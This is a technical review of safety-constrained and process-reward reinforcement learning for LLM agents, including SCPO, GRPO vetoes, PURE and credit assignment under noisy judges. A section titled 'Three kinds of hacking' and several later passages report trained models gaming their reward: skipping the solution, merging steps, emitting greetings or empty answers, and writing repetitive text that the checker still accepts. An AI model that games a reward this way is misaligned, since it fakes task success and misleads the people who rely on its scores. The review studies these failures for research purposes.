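Enforcing a separate constraint at every step is expensive, because the computation grows almost with the cube of the number of steps. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead limit the highest cost in a trajectory. Their method, SCPO, tracks the running maximum $M_t$, the highest cost before turn $t$, which is the mirror image of the running minimum. Each turn's increment is

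$$D_t=\max(c_t-M_t,\,0),$$

and the first turn's increment is its own cost. The increments add up to the highest cost in the trajectory. SCPO maximizes the usual discounted sum of task rewards subject to $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t D_t]\le w$, where $w$ is the limit.

SCPO makes small updates, and a theorem bounds how much each one can raise the expected maximum cost. The method searches for the best update that would stay within the limit even if the cost rose by that much. In theory, every new policy therefore meets the limit, but in practice the calculation relies on samples and approximations, which sometimes leave no acceptable update. SCPO then takes a recovery step that only reduces cost.

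Most of the increments are zero, as with the running minimum, so the network that predicts them is hard to train. Dropping some of those zeros from the network's training data raised a simulated drone's rewards and brought its costs close to zero.

The main tests used 14 tasks in which simulated robots travel to a goal past hazards or pillars. Every constrained method had a cost limit of zero. The table shows the total cost per attempt for four of the tasks, with the task reward in parentheses, averaged over two training runs. CPO, an earlier method, makes similarly cautious updates but limits the summed cost.

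| Task | No constraint | Lagrange multiplier | CPO | SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, 8 hazards | 0.54 (2.58) | 0.51 (2.59) | 0.29 (2.64) | 0.14 (2.58) |
| Point robot, 8 pillars | 3.48 (2.61) | 0.66 (2.62) | 0.57 (2.64) | 0.26 (2.42) |
| Drone, 8 hazards | 0.46 (2.42) | 0.20 (2.42) | 0.69 (2.42) | 0.05 (2.38) |
| Four-legged robot, 8 hazards | 0.19 (2.62) | 0.17 (2.63) | 0.13 (2.61) | 0.03 (2.59) |

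SCPO had the lowest average cost per step in all 14 tasks. Its task reward was within 3% of the unconstrained agent's in every task except the one with eight pillars, where it was 7% lower. Scaling up the Lagrange multiplier instead reduced costs but made the robot learn its task much more slowly.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues attribute the other methods' failures to their use of summed costs. But when the limit is zero, constraining the sum rules out the same behaviour as constraining the maximum. SCPO's advantage must therefore come from how it learns. The tests don't show what happens when the limit allows some cost. In a further test with a humanoid robot, SCPO again had the lowest cost per step, but its total cost was higher than that of several other methods because its cautious detours took longer.

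### Why an expected maximum is not a guarantee

Like the expected minimum, the expected maximum can hide rare disasters. For example, a policy whose highest cost is 0 in 99 attempts out of 100 and 10 in the other one meets a limit of 0.1. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, address this by adding the variance of the maximum cost $M$ to the constraint:

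$$\mathbb{E}[M]+k\,\mathrm{Var}[M]\le w.$$

The variance in this example is about 1, so with $k=1$ the left side is about 1.1 and the policy fails. The researchers prove that the maximum cost stays within the bound with a probability of at least

$$1-\frac{1}{k^2\psi+1},$$

where $\psi$ is the smallest variance that any policy can have. The guarantee is weak if $\psi$ is small. With $\psi=0.01$, setting $k$ to 10 guarantees only 50%, and a 95% guarantee needs a $k$ of about 44. The developer also has to choose $k$ again if the cost scale changes, because the variance is in squared units. In simulated robot tasks, the method handled step-by-step limits better than earlier methods did.

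A guarantee for every trajectory would be stronger, but Zhao, Li and colleagues consider it impractical without a model of the environment. The maximum cost is random and may have no upper limit, and training covers only a sample of trajectories. According to the survey, methods that stay safe even during training generally need advance knowledge of the system, such as its equations of motion or a simulator, and nobody has equations for how a website or a customer will respond.

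Developers can still block particular actions outright. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a test of clinical agents, includes a training method that gives zero probability to any action not permitted at that step and scores safety separately. Zhao, Chen and colleagues also recommend a separate safety monitor when SCPO's policies control anything safety-critical.

### Constraints in GRPO

A Lagrange multiplier can stop working in GRPO. If the developer subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, changing $\lambda$ also changes the divisor. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and Rowe, 2026) points out that raising one multiplier therefore changes the weight of the task reward and of every other constraint.

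*Safety as a Budget* reports an extreme case in which the multiplier for harm entered as a factor of $1+\lambda$, which the division cancelled. The multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without affecting the policy. The harm rate in tests was 10.2%, compared with 8.9% for ordinary GRPO, so the budget hadn't reduced harm.

The remedy is to normalize the reward and the cost separately and combine them afterwards:

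$$\hat A=\hat A_{\text{reward}}-\lambda\,\hat A_{\text{cost}}.$$

Girgis and colleagues tested constrained GRPO on a grid world, a driving benchmark and mathematical problems. It satisfied the constraints better than the alternatives, with equal or better task performance.

### A veto for caregiver agents

T²-GRPO, the method in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, replaces the multiplier with a veto. A 9-billion-parameter model talks to a simulated dementia patient for up to ten turns and makes ten attempts at each scenario. Training uses three kinds of signal:

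- Turn rewards measure how much the patient's distress and resistance fell after each reply, on scales from 0 to 3.
- Trajectory rewards come from a language model that grades progress on the care task, the caregiver's manner and the patient's state at the end.
- A separate safety check sets $c=1$ if the caregiver endorsed a dangerous plan, proposed or threatened harm, permitted something unsafe, or coerced a patient who was already upset.

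The first two kinds supply five performance signals. T²-GRPO turns each into a rank within the group, scaled from −1 to 1, and adds the ranks to get a performance advantage between −5 and 5. The safety check then decides whether the attempt keeps it:

$$A_{i,t}=\begin{cases}A^{\text{perf}}_{i,t}&\text{if }c_i=0\\-16&\text{if }c_i=1.\end{cases}$$

The −16 applies to every turn of the violating attempt. The veto comes after normalization, so GRPO's division can't shrink it. No clean attempt can fall below −5, so every violating attempt ranks below every clean one.

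The separation is incomplete in two ways. First, the method still includes violating attempts when it ranks performance, so one that did very well on the task lowers the ranks of the clean attempts. Second, as with any fixed penalty, training can still favor risky actions. An action that raises a clean attempt's advantage by 1 is still beneficial on average if it causes a violation less than once in 17 attempts. A Lagrange multiplier would rise if violations stayed too common, but the penalty of 16 is fixed.

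The researchers tested the veto with and without the other changes:

| Training method | Care quality (0 to 1) | Conversations with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety as one of five normalized rewards | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| The same, plus the veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| Ranks and turn rewards, no veto | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| Ranks, turn rewards and the veto | 0.82 | 2.1% |

On its own, the veto cut violations by almost two-thirds but slightly lowered the quality of care. The researchers think it made the agent more cautious without teaching it to give better care. When training already included ranks and turn rewards, adding the veto cut violations by more than two-thirds without lowering average quality.

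This is good evidence that a strong, separate safety signal can work without hurting task performance. It is weaker evidence for the veto itself, because the researchers didn't test a soft penalty of similar strength applied after normalization. Although the veto is absolute in how it ranks attempts, the agent still commits violations in about one conversation in 50.

### Severity, failed groups and the threshold

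A yes-or-no veto does not account for severity. An agent gets −16 whether it lets a confused patient go out alone at night or commits all four kinds of violation. After the first violation, nothing the agent does changes its advantage, so training does not reward it for limiting the damage.

T²-GRPO partly makes up for this by leaving lesser faults to the graded rewards. For example, belittling language lowers the score for manner, and distress counts on every turn. Yes-or-no costs can also be enough to learn from. In SCPO's pillar tasks, the cost was 1 for touching a pillar and 0 otherwise, and the total cost fell below 0.01 with either one pillar or four. Over many attempts, such costs average out to the probability of a violation, which is graded, but this takes far more attempts when violations are rare.

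Groups in which every attempt fails are harder to learn from. If all ten attempts have the same cost, normalizing the costs gives zero for each, so the multiplier has no effect. T²-GRPO doesn't subtract a group average from the veto, so all ten attempts get −16. Training then discourages everything the agent tried without favouring any alternative. Starting from a reasonably safe agent makes such groups less common. Training on example conversations had reduced violations from 22.4% to 14.1% before reinforcement learning began. SCPO's recovery step also helps an agent that is over its limit, but only if some actions cost less than others.

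A separate safety check also depends on where its threshold lies. T²-GRPO's safety judge is instructed to flag serious violations and ignore minor imperfections. As a check, the researchers had the training judge and a model from another developer assess 2,000 of the final agent's conversations. The two disagreed on only 47, mostly about whether a caregiver was being firm or coercive. They never disagreed when a violation involved physical danger or explicit abuse.

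However, the paper reports a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.87. With 47 disagreements, that kappa means each judge flagged roughly 10% of the conversations. The model that scored the main tests flagged 2.1% of conversations in similar scenarios with the same safety rubric. The measured violation rate therefore seems to depend heavily on which model applies the threshold.

Budgets have the same weakness. In *Safety as a Budget*, one scorer overstated the refusal rate by 0.16, so the multiplier for refusals climbed to between 1.5 and 3.0, although the model was wrongly refusing only 2% of legitimate requests. The harm rate was 7.6%, little better than the 8.9% for ordinary GRPO. The paper's remedy includes calibrating the scores that control the multiplier, so that the budget limits the model's actual refusal rate.

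## How the trajectory score reaches individual turns

The minimum identifies the worst turn of a trajectory, but basic GRPO still gives every turn of an attempt the same advantage, as *AgentOPSD* (2026) points out. *ProAS* (2026) calls this the "dilemma of uniform credit assignment". A's file deletion therefore gets the same advantage as its nine good turns, whether the trajectory score is the mean or the minimum.

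Over enough attempts, shared credit still favors good turns over bad ones. Suppose the agent often opens a certain folder early on, which doesn't affect whether it later deletes a file. Attempts with and without a deletion contain that turn equally often, so its positive and negative advantages tend to cancel. The deletion occurs only in attempts with a low minimum score, so its advantages tend to be negative.

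Applying the trajectory score to every turn adds noise. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) describes routine turns as adding variance to the training update without adding any expected signal. The problem is probably worse with the minimum than with the mean, because every turn's score affects the mean a little, while only the worst turn, and any turns that made it more likely, affect the minimum. In a 100-turn attempt with one lapse, more than 90 turns could contribute only noise.

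### Scoring each turn separately

A more direct remedy is to give each turn its own advantage. In *MTDrive* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts a four-second path for a car, a simulator reports problems such as collisions, and the model revises its draft. If the first draft is poor and the second is good, GRPO can reward both. Li and colleagues instead compare each draft with the same-numbered draft in the other attempts:

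$$\hat A_{i,j}=\frac{r_{i,j}-\mathrm{mean}(r_{1,j},\dots,r_{G,j})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{1,j},\dots,r_{G,j})},$$

where $r_{i,j}$ is the score of turn $j$ in attempt $i$. For trajectories A and B, this gives A's nine good turns +1 and the deletion −1. There is no trajectory score left to aggregate, so the nine good turns can't make up for the bad one.

But each turn now gets credit or blame only for its own score. If an agent opens the wrong folder on turn 4 and deletes its contents on turn 5, turn 4 isn't penalized unless the judge marked it down too. Comparing turns by number also assumes that turns with the same number serve similar purposes. That makes sense for successive drafts of one path, but the fifth turn may be a search in one shopping attempt and a purchase in another.

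PPO can already assign different credit to different parts of an attempt, because it combines later rewards with a second network's predictions. In *C3*, Jian, Pan and colleagues (2026) checked how well this works for agents that answer questions by searching. They used simple rules to flag malformed tool calls and repeated searches. In one PPO run, 29% of the tokens in the flagged passages had positive advantages, so training was making them more likely.

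After PPO calculates its advantages, C³ reverses the positive ones in flagged turns. The reversal is stronger for more serious faults and for actions the model was more confident in. The comparison method instead subtracts a penalty from the reward at the faulty turn, which lets PPO spread the penalty to other turns.

Average accuracy on seven sets of questions was 47.8% with PPO, 47.1% with the turn penalty and 50.2% with C³. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the success rate with the turn penalty fell from 69.0% to 11.2% late in training, as the model's final reasoning grew longer until it ran out of space. With C³, the success rate fell from 66.2% to 60.8%.

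This suggests that putting a penalty on the right turn isn't enough if the training method then spreads it to other turns. The evidence is thin, though. About two-thirds of the question-answering gain came from one of the seven question sets, and the reported spread comes from sampling answers repeatedly, not from repeating the training. Flagged faults didn't become much more common during the WebShop collapse, so its cause is uncertain.

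### PURE's rule

Cheng and colleagues kept the minimum but changed which steps receive it. PURE trains language models on mathematical problems, with a process reward model as the judge. If step $w$ has the lowest score in a solution of $n$ steps, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n)&\text{if }t\le w\\0&\text{if }t>w.\end{cases}$$

Every step up to and including the worst one gets the lowest score in the solution, and every later step gets 0. The reasoning is that the earlier steps led the model to the worst one, while the later steps had no effect on the minimum. In the five-turn trajectory that scored 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, the first four turns would get 0.1 and the last would get 0.

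PURE adds one line of arithmetic that multiplies each score by its soft-minimum weight. For each step, ordinary training code then adds up the weighted scores from that step to the end. At a very low temperature, only the worst step keeps a nonzero score, so the total is the minimum score for every step up to and including the worst one, and zero for every step after it.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the effect with a nine-step solution from training. The first three steps plan the solution, and the other six carry it out incorrectly. The last row of the table is calculated with their formula at a temperature of 0.1, which they used in training, instead of the 1 in their illustration. All credits are shown before a baseline is subtracted.

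| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Summed credit | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| PURE, temperature 1 | −0.14 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.32 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| PURE, temperature 0.1 | −0.66 | −0.66 | −0.66 | −0.66 | −0.66 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

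Summed credit makes the planning steps more likely and the attempt to solve the problem less likely, so the model learns to plan without solving. PURE makes all nine steps less likely, as a reward based on the final answer would.

At a temperature of 1, the largest reduction falls on step 5, the first wrong step, which Cheng and colleagues present as an advantage of the rule. At 0.1 that advantage disappears, because the four good steps before step 5 get the same credit as step 5 itself. In practice, then, PURE is close to shared credit, except that it doesn't penalize the steps after the worst one. A harmless early step is still penalized, and correcting that takes other attempts at the task.

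PURE can also fail to penalize a second violation. If an agent deletes a file on turn 5 and commits a slightly less serious violation on turn 8, PURE assigns no penalty to turn 8.

### What happened in training

Cheng and colleagues trained three models from the Qwen2.5 family on about 8,000 problems. The table gives the average accuracy of each model's best saved version on five mathematics benchmarks.

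| Training signal | 7B maths model | 7B general model | 1.5B maths model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5 | 38.6 | 33.5 |
| Answer checking only | 48.3 | 43.8 | 40.6 |
| PURE, step scores only | 49.3 | 45.6 | 40.3 |
| PURE, plus true answers for a tenth of problems | 53.3 | 47.6 | 43.3 |

With summed credit, training of the 7B maths model collapsed at about step 25, with or without the true answers. By step 80, the model's average accuracy was around 30%, well below where it had started. With PURE, the models reached the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks in about 30% as many training steps as with answer checking.

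The collapse is good evidence against summing this judge's scores, but it doesn't show that the minimum works better than the mean. A sum can grow with the number of steps, and Cheng and colleagues didn't test the mean, which would have removed that effect.

The five benchmark scores listed for the 7B maths model trained with only step scores average 48.3, not the reported 49.3, so either the average or one of the scores is wrong. If the average is wrong, PURE with only step scores did no better than answer checking on this model. The mixed signal beat answer checking by 5 points on average, but 4.5 of those points came from one benchmark, AMC23, where the model scored 82.5 instead of 60. The mixed signal did lead on all three models, however.

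In the temperature experiment, lowering the temperature from 0.1 to 0.01, which brings the score closer to the true minimum, had no visible benefit. On the general model, average accuracy was 45.6 at 0.1 and 42.8 at both 0.01 and 1. These gaps are too small for single runs to establish the best setting.

### Three kinds of hacking

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, presents PURE as a solution to the problem of good steps making up for bad ones. Cheng and colleagues are more cautious about reward hacking in general. With step scores alone, it still appeared at about step 270 on the 7B maths model, and they consider it inevitable without some true answers. They describe three kinds:

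- Planning without solving. Asked to compute a trigonometric expression, a model listed the identities it would use and never put in the numbers. Summed credit causes this, because planning steps score well.
- One enormous step. The judge treats a blank line as the end of a step, so the model stopped leaving blank lines. This happened with a baseline that subtracted an average step score at every step, which penalized solutions with more steps.
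- No solution at all. The model wrote "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or returned nothing. The judge reads from left to right and can't tell that no solution will follow, so it scores the empty opening highly.

PURE's minimum prevents the first kind fairly well, and a baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps prevents the second. The minimum can't fix the third, because a harmless greeting contains no bad step.

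True answers helped with the third kind but didn't fully prevent it. In a run that doubled the weight on step scores, the model began producing long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker still marked as correct. Training collapsed within five updates. Counting detectably repetitive answers as wrong didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words.

In later tests, PURE's stability depended on the judge. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, ran PURE's code three times with each of two judges of their own. One judge was trained on human labels of correct and incorrect steps. The other was trained without any labels, using the probabilities that its underlying language model gave to each step being correct or incorrect.

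When trained only on step scores from the labelled judge, the 7B maths model collapsed in fewer than 50 updates, not much later than training with summed credit had collapsed in the original experiment. With the unlabelled judge, both maths models finished all 532 updates with no sign of hacking. The general model eventually exploited both judges, giving empty or meaningless answers after about 30 updates with the labelled judge and sensible but single-step answers after about 100 with the unlabelled one.

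PURE's rule was the same in all these runs, so it can't explain why only some were stable. The comparison with the original experiment is harder to interpret because Gadetsky and colleagues used twice the learning rate that Cheng and colleagues had used for step scores alone. The higher rate may have caused the early collapse.

### Checking the rule against the exact gradient

Does PURE's credit at least push each step in the right direction? This can be worked out from the definitions, without an experiment.

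The policy gradient stays correct if we subtract from a step's credit any quantity that was fixed before the step. The lowest score so far, $h_t$, is such a quantity, so the final minimum minus $h_t$ is an exact credit for step $t$. The rewritten rewards from that step onward add up to the same value. PURE instead gives the step the final minimum if a new low is still to come and zero if not, without subtracting $h_t$. Whether a new low comes can depend on the step itself.

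Suppose the first step of a two-step solution scored 0.3, and the second scores either 0.1 or 0.9.

| Score of second step | Final minimum | Exact credit | PURE's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

PURE ranks the bad step above the good one. The bad step gets 0.1 because it is now the worst step, while the good step gets zero because it comes after the worst step. Subtracting the same baseline from both doesn't change their order. The soft version has the same problem. At a temperature of 0.1, it gives the bad step about 0.09 and the good step about 0.002. Shared credit avoids this mistake because it compares whole attempts, whose minimums are 0.1 with the bad step and 0.3 with the good one.

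Negative scores for bad steps remove the reversal. Suppose the judge's scale runs from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. The first step then scores −0.4, and the second scores −0.8 if it is bad and 0.8 if it is good. PURE's credit is −0.8 for the bad step and 0 for the good one, so the good step correctly gets more credit. PURE's judge gives negative scores to steps it rates as wrong, as the nine-step example shows, so the original experiments mostly avoided the problem. The reversal can still occur when every score so far is positive, but in that case the judge has rated all the steps as acceptable.

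PURE still penalizes a trivial new low about as severely as the original mistake. After a score of −0.4, a step at −0.41 lowers the minimum by only 0.01 but receives a credit of −0.41, while a step at −0.39 receives zero.

Many judges score turns from 0 to 1, and training an agent on such scores with PURE's rule could favour a second, worse lapse over a recovery. Subtracting 1 from every score prevents this reversal, and subtracting the running minimum from the credit also corrects the credit's size.

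### An early comparison

*Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (Pan, Lialin and colleagues, 2023) trained models with a reward at the end of each solution, calculated as the average, product, maximum or minimum of the step scores. A fifth version used a judge that scored the whole solution. Training on the maximum gave the best results on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, while the whole-solution judge did best on the harder MATH problems. The average and the minimum reduced accuracy significantly.

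The result is now mainly of historical interest. The model had 1.3 billion parameters and the judges had 300 million, and the researchers used different batch sizes and learning rates for different rules. PURE later did much better with a minimum, but its models and judge were also far stronger, so we can't tell whether its way of distributing credit made the difference.

### Summing later scores, but only when needed

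*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) returned to summed credit, but it uses the judge's step scores only when every attempt in a group is wrong and ordinary GRPO provides no training signal. At the start of training, the paper's 1.5B model failed every attempt on 46% of MATH problems. When a group has both right and wrong final answers, the method ignores the judge.

In those groups, a step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later scores in the solution. VeriGate then subtracts the average credit over all steps in the group and divides by the standard deviation. A step can therefore get credit for making good later steps possible, which it couldn't if turns were compared only on their own scores.

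Agrawal and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table shows the 1.5B model's average scores across six mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO scored 24.8.

| Credit from step scores | Used on every problem | Used only when all attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Product, shared by the whole solution | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| Own and later scores, summed | 21.7 | 27.8 |
| Own score only | Not reported | 25.3 |

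The restriction matters more than how credit reaches the steps. It raised the shared product's result from 10.0 to 26.7, within about a point of the full method. But when the judge scored every problem, summed credit did far better than the shared product. Detailed credit seems to help most when the judge has a lot of influence. Agrawal and colleagues also describe trajectory minimums as brittle, but they tested only products, so their results don't settle whether summed credit beats PURE's rule.

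Even without the restriction, VeriGate's sum didn't collapse as PURE's summed version did, though it performed worse than ordinary GRPO. Its formula still has a length problem because, when scores are positive, a step earns more credit the more steps follow it. In a ten-step solution where every step scores 0.7, the first step's credit is 7.0 and the last step's is 0.7. If all attempts score this way, the first five steps get positive advantages and the last five get negative ones, although all ten are equally good. The restriction limits the damage by not using the judge in any group that contains a correct answer.

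### Asking a model about each step

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, tested step credit on agents rather than mathematical solutions. They used a commercial model to estimate the probability that each step had made progress towards completing the task. The model needed no examples of good and bad steps. Their method compares each probability with the average for all steps in the group and adds the result to GRPO's advantage.

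In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 66.3% to 90.0% in familiar rooms and from 63.7% to 92.9% in new ones, averaged over three training runs. In WebShop it rose from 59.1% to 72.2%. The credit was especially useful early in training. In the first round on ALFWorld, all eight attempts failed in 9 of the 16 groups, but the model's answers still distinguished useful steps from idle ones.

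In WebShop, an untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases get low scores and searches get high ones. Comparing every step with the overall average taught the agent to keep browsing and buy less. Fan and colleagues instead compared purchases with purchases and searches with searches. A similar problem could affect safety training. If an agent handles deletions badly at first, comparing them with all other turns may teach it never to delete anything, including files the user wants deleted.

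The source of the scores also mattered. When Fan and colleagues replaced the scoring model with a rule that gave full marks to any valid, non-repeated step that had an effect, the agent learned to look around and check its inventory. After 60 rounds, it succeeded in 11% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37% for ordinary GRPO and 72% with the model's scores.

These are the strongest results for turn-level credit on agents, but they concern progress rather than harm. The method also credits each step only for itself, so, like Li and colleagues' approach, it can give a good score to a turn that sets up a later lapse.

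### What would settle the point

More accurate turn-level credit could make the choice between the sum and the minimum less important. In trajectory A, the deletion scores 0.1 where a good turn would have scored 0.9. With accurate credit, a sum discourages the deletion unless it raises later scores by more than 0.8 in total. Under the minimum, no later gain can make up for it. The two rules therefore differ mainly in how they treat lapses that raise later scores, such as skipping a safety check to finish sooner.

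An experiment could separate the effect of the return from the effect of how it reaches the turns by varying both while keeping the agent, tasks and judge fixed. It would train on the mean and on the minimum, each with shared credit and with exact credit, and include PURE's rule as a further comparison. None of the experiments above does this. If the mean with exact credit prevented as many lapses as the minimum, much of the apparent case for worst-turn reward would be a case for better credit assignment.

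A researcher could also measure a turn's effect directly by rewinding trajectory A to just before the deletion, then running 50 continuations in which the agent deletes the file and 50 in which it does something else. They would record the lowest score in each complete trajectory and average these scores within each group. The difference between the two averages estimates the deletion's effect on the expected minimum. Repeating this for other turns, including those that only set up the lapse, would show which credit rule best matches the turns' actual effects.

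*ProAS* describes a similar test of task success, which blocks the agent's original action at various points and samples 50 continuations. VinePPO, a training method from 2024, uses the same principle to estimate the value of intermediate steps by averaging over fresh continuations. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes these estimates as unbiased.

Testing all ten turns of one trajectory this way would take 1,000 continuations and require an environment that can be rewound. Rewinding is easy with a simulated file system but usually impossible on a live website. The judge would still assign the lowest scores, so a judge that often marks good turns as bad would distort the measurement as well as the training.

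## Noisy judges and the downward bias of the minimum

A low minimum can mean that the agent did something harmful on one turn, or that the judge scored one too low by mistake. The second explanation becomes more likely as trajectories get longer, because each extra turn is another chance for a scoring error and the minimum keeps only the lowest score.

Suppose the correct score for every turn is 0.8, and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The expected mean score is then 0.8 for any number of turns. The expected minimum is lower, because the lowest score is nearly always one that the judge set too low. It is below 0.8 by about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 turns, 2.2 for 50 and 2.5 for 100, which gives expected minimums of about 0.65, 0.58 and 0.55.

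Judges also occasionally make gross errors, such as labeling a harmless command destructive. If that happens independently on 1% of good turns, the share of clean $n$-turn trajectories with at least one false alarm is $1-0.99^n$.

| Turns | Expected mean | Expected minimum | Clean trajectories with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 10% |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 40% |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 63% |

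### How often judges raise false alarms

Some evidence on whether 1% is realistic comes from ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 mathematical solutions in which experts marked the first wrong step. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports how often various judges accept a flawless solution and how often they find the first error in a flawed one. The table gives results for GSM8K, the easiest part of ProcessBench, and OlympiadBench, one of the hardest.

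| Judge's training labels | Flawless solutions cleared, GSM8K | Flawless solutions cleared, OlympiadBench | First errors found, GSM8K | First errors found, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated completions (Math-Shepherd data) | 95.9% | 93.8% | 46.4% | 7.4% |
| Repeated completions, cleaned (SCAN-Pro) | 90.7% | 47.8% | 72.9% | 44.2% |
| Human labels | 95.3% | 87.3% | 53.1% | 35.7% |
| Repeated completions plus a larger model | 96.4% | 85.5% | 72.0% | 55.7% |

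The solutions average about seven steps. If mistakes were independent, SCAN-Pro's false-alarm rate would be roughly 1% to 2% per step on GSM8K and 10% on OlympiadBench. At 10%, about one in 200 clean 50-turn trajectories would have no false alarms.

A judge can avoid false alarms by flagging very little, but then it misses most of the real errors, as the first row shows. The last row is more encouraging because that judge finds more errors than the human-labelled one while raising a similar number of false alarms.

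These are mathematical solutions, and agents may be harder to judge. On difficult computer-use tasks, most of the flags from Wan and colleagues' judge were false alarms.

### What the mean misses

The mean has the opposite weakness, because it can hide a real lapse. If one turn in 50 deserves 0.2 and the other 49 deserve 0.9, the lapse lowers the mean by 0.014. That drop is no larger than the typical measurement error, since with the same judge as before, the standard error of a 50-turn mean is $0.1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.014.

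One way to compare the rules is to pair this trajectory with a clean one, in which all 50 turns deserve 0.9, and measure how often each rule scores the clean one higher. The results below assume that a false alarm gives a good turn the same low score as the lapse, and they count a tie as half right.

| False alarms per good turn | Mean is right | Minimum is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | Nearly always |
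| 1% | 72% | 82% |
| 10% | 61% | 55% |

When the judge makes only small errors, the minimum is far better than the mean at detecting a serious lapse, despite its bias. Gross errors make it less reliable. The two rules perform about equally when the false-alarm rate is around 2.5%, and above that the mean does better because it reflects how many scores are low, not just the lowest one. With the same judge, the minimum could therefore do better than the mean on easy tasks and worse on hard ones.

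The break-even point depends on the example. A milder lapse is harder to find under either rule, and longer trajectories contain more false alarms.

### What noise does to training

The downward bias is harmless in the common case where GRPO compares attempts at the same task that all have the same number of turns. If every attempt has 50 turns, the bias lowers each one's expected minimum by the same amount, and subtracting the group average removes it.

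Noise in the judge's scores lowers the minimum more in longer attempts. Take two attempts whose turns all deserve 0.8, one with 10 turns and one with 50. The lowest of the 60 scores is equally likely to fall on any turn, so 83% of the time it falls in the longer attempt, and the shorter one has the higher minimum although it is no better. This percentage is the same however large the errors are, as long as they are independent and follow the same distribution on every turn. Training on the minimum therefore favours short attempts even if the agent never deliberately stops early.

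False alarms also affect attempts of equal length. In a group of eight clean 50-turn attempts with a 1% false-alarm rate per turn, about three will contain a false alarm. If we ignore the smaller errors, those three get an advantage of −1.3 and the other five get +0.8. Basic GRPO then makes everything the agent did in the three less likely. Over many groups this effect mostly cancels out if the false alarms occur at random.

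Qiu and colleagues found that existing judges of data-analysis agents tended to score ordinary exploration as a fatal mistake in attempts that reached the right answer. In one example, an agent guesses the name of a column, gets an error message and learns what the file contains. If the lowest step score sets the score of the whole attempt, one such misjudged step would decide it, so an agent could learn to stop exploring.

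The same judges missed errors that produced no error message. One agent said it had drawn a 5.5-kilometre buffer zone on a map. The program ran without an error message and the judge marked the step correct, but the zone wasn't there. An aggregation rule only combines the judge's scores, so it can't detect an error that the judge marked correct.

### Errors that averaging does not cancel

The mean's advantage under noise depends on the judge's errors being independent across turns. Suppose a quarter of the variance in those errors is shared by all turns of an attempt, perhaps because the judge marks down the agent's writing style. The standard error of a 50-turn mean then rises from 0.014 to 0.051, and adding turns cannot bring it below 0.05. The lapse that lowered the mean by 0.014 is now far too small to detect.

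Shared errors reduce the minimum's bias a little, because only the part of the error that varies between turns pushes the lowest score below the rest. With them, the expected minimum in the first example would be about 0.61 instead of 0.58.

Ding and colleagues found one source of shared errors in how developers label training data for judges. A model finishes each partial solution eight times, and a step is labelled correct if at least one of the eight attempts reaches the right answer. On questions the model can rarely solve, it fails even from a correct step, so good steps are labelled wrong. A bad step may also be labelled correct on an easy question because the model repairs the mistake. With one labelling model, 52% of the solutions were mislabelled before cleaning and 29% afterwards. With another, the share fell from 56% to 19%.

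GRPO removes some of the judge's error. If the judge is too harsh by the same amount on every attempt at a question, subtracting the group average cancels the error. But an error caused by the style of a single attempt stays in the advantage, whether the return is a mean or a minimum.

### Ways to reduce the damage

A soft minimum limits the bias from small errors. For a long clean trajectory with normal errors, its expected value approaches

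$$\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{\eta},$$

where $\mu$ is the true score of every turn, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $\eta$ is the temperature. With a true score of 0.8 and both $\sigma$ and $\eta$ at 0.1, that is 0.7, and the bias then stops growing with length. The soft minimum still reacts strongly to a real lapse: with 49 turns at 0.9 and one at 0.2, it is 0.23. But a turn that the judge wrongly scores at 0.2 has exactly the same effect, so the soft minimum is no protection against false alarms.

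Averaging the worst few turns makes the reward depend less on any single noisy score. If a developer averages the worst tenth, a clean trajectory that deserves 0.8 scores about 0.65 at 10 turns and 0.63 at both 50 and 100, so length hardly matters. If the developer always averages the worst two turns, the score falls from 0.67 at 10 turns to 0.57 at 100. But in a long trajectory, averaging the worst tenth dilutes a single lapse more than averaging the worst two turns does, because it includes more turns.

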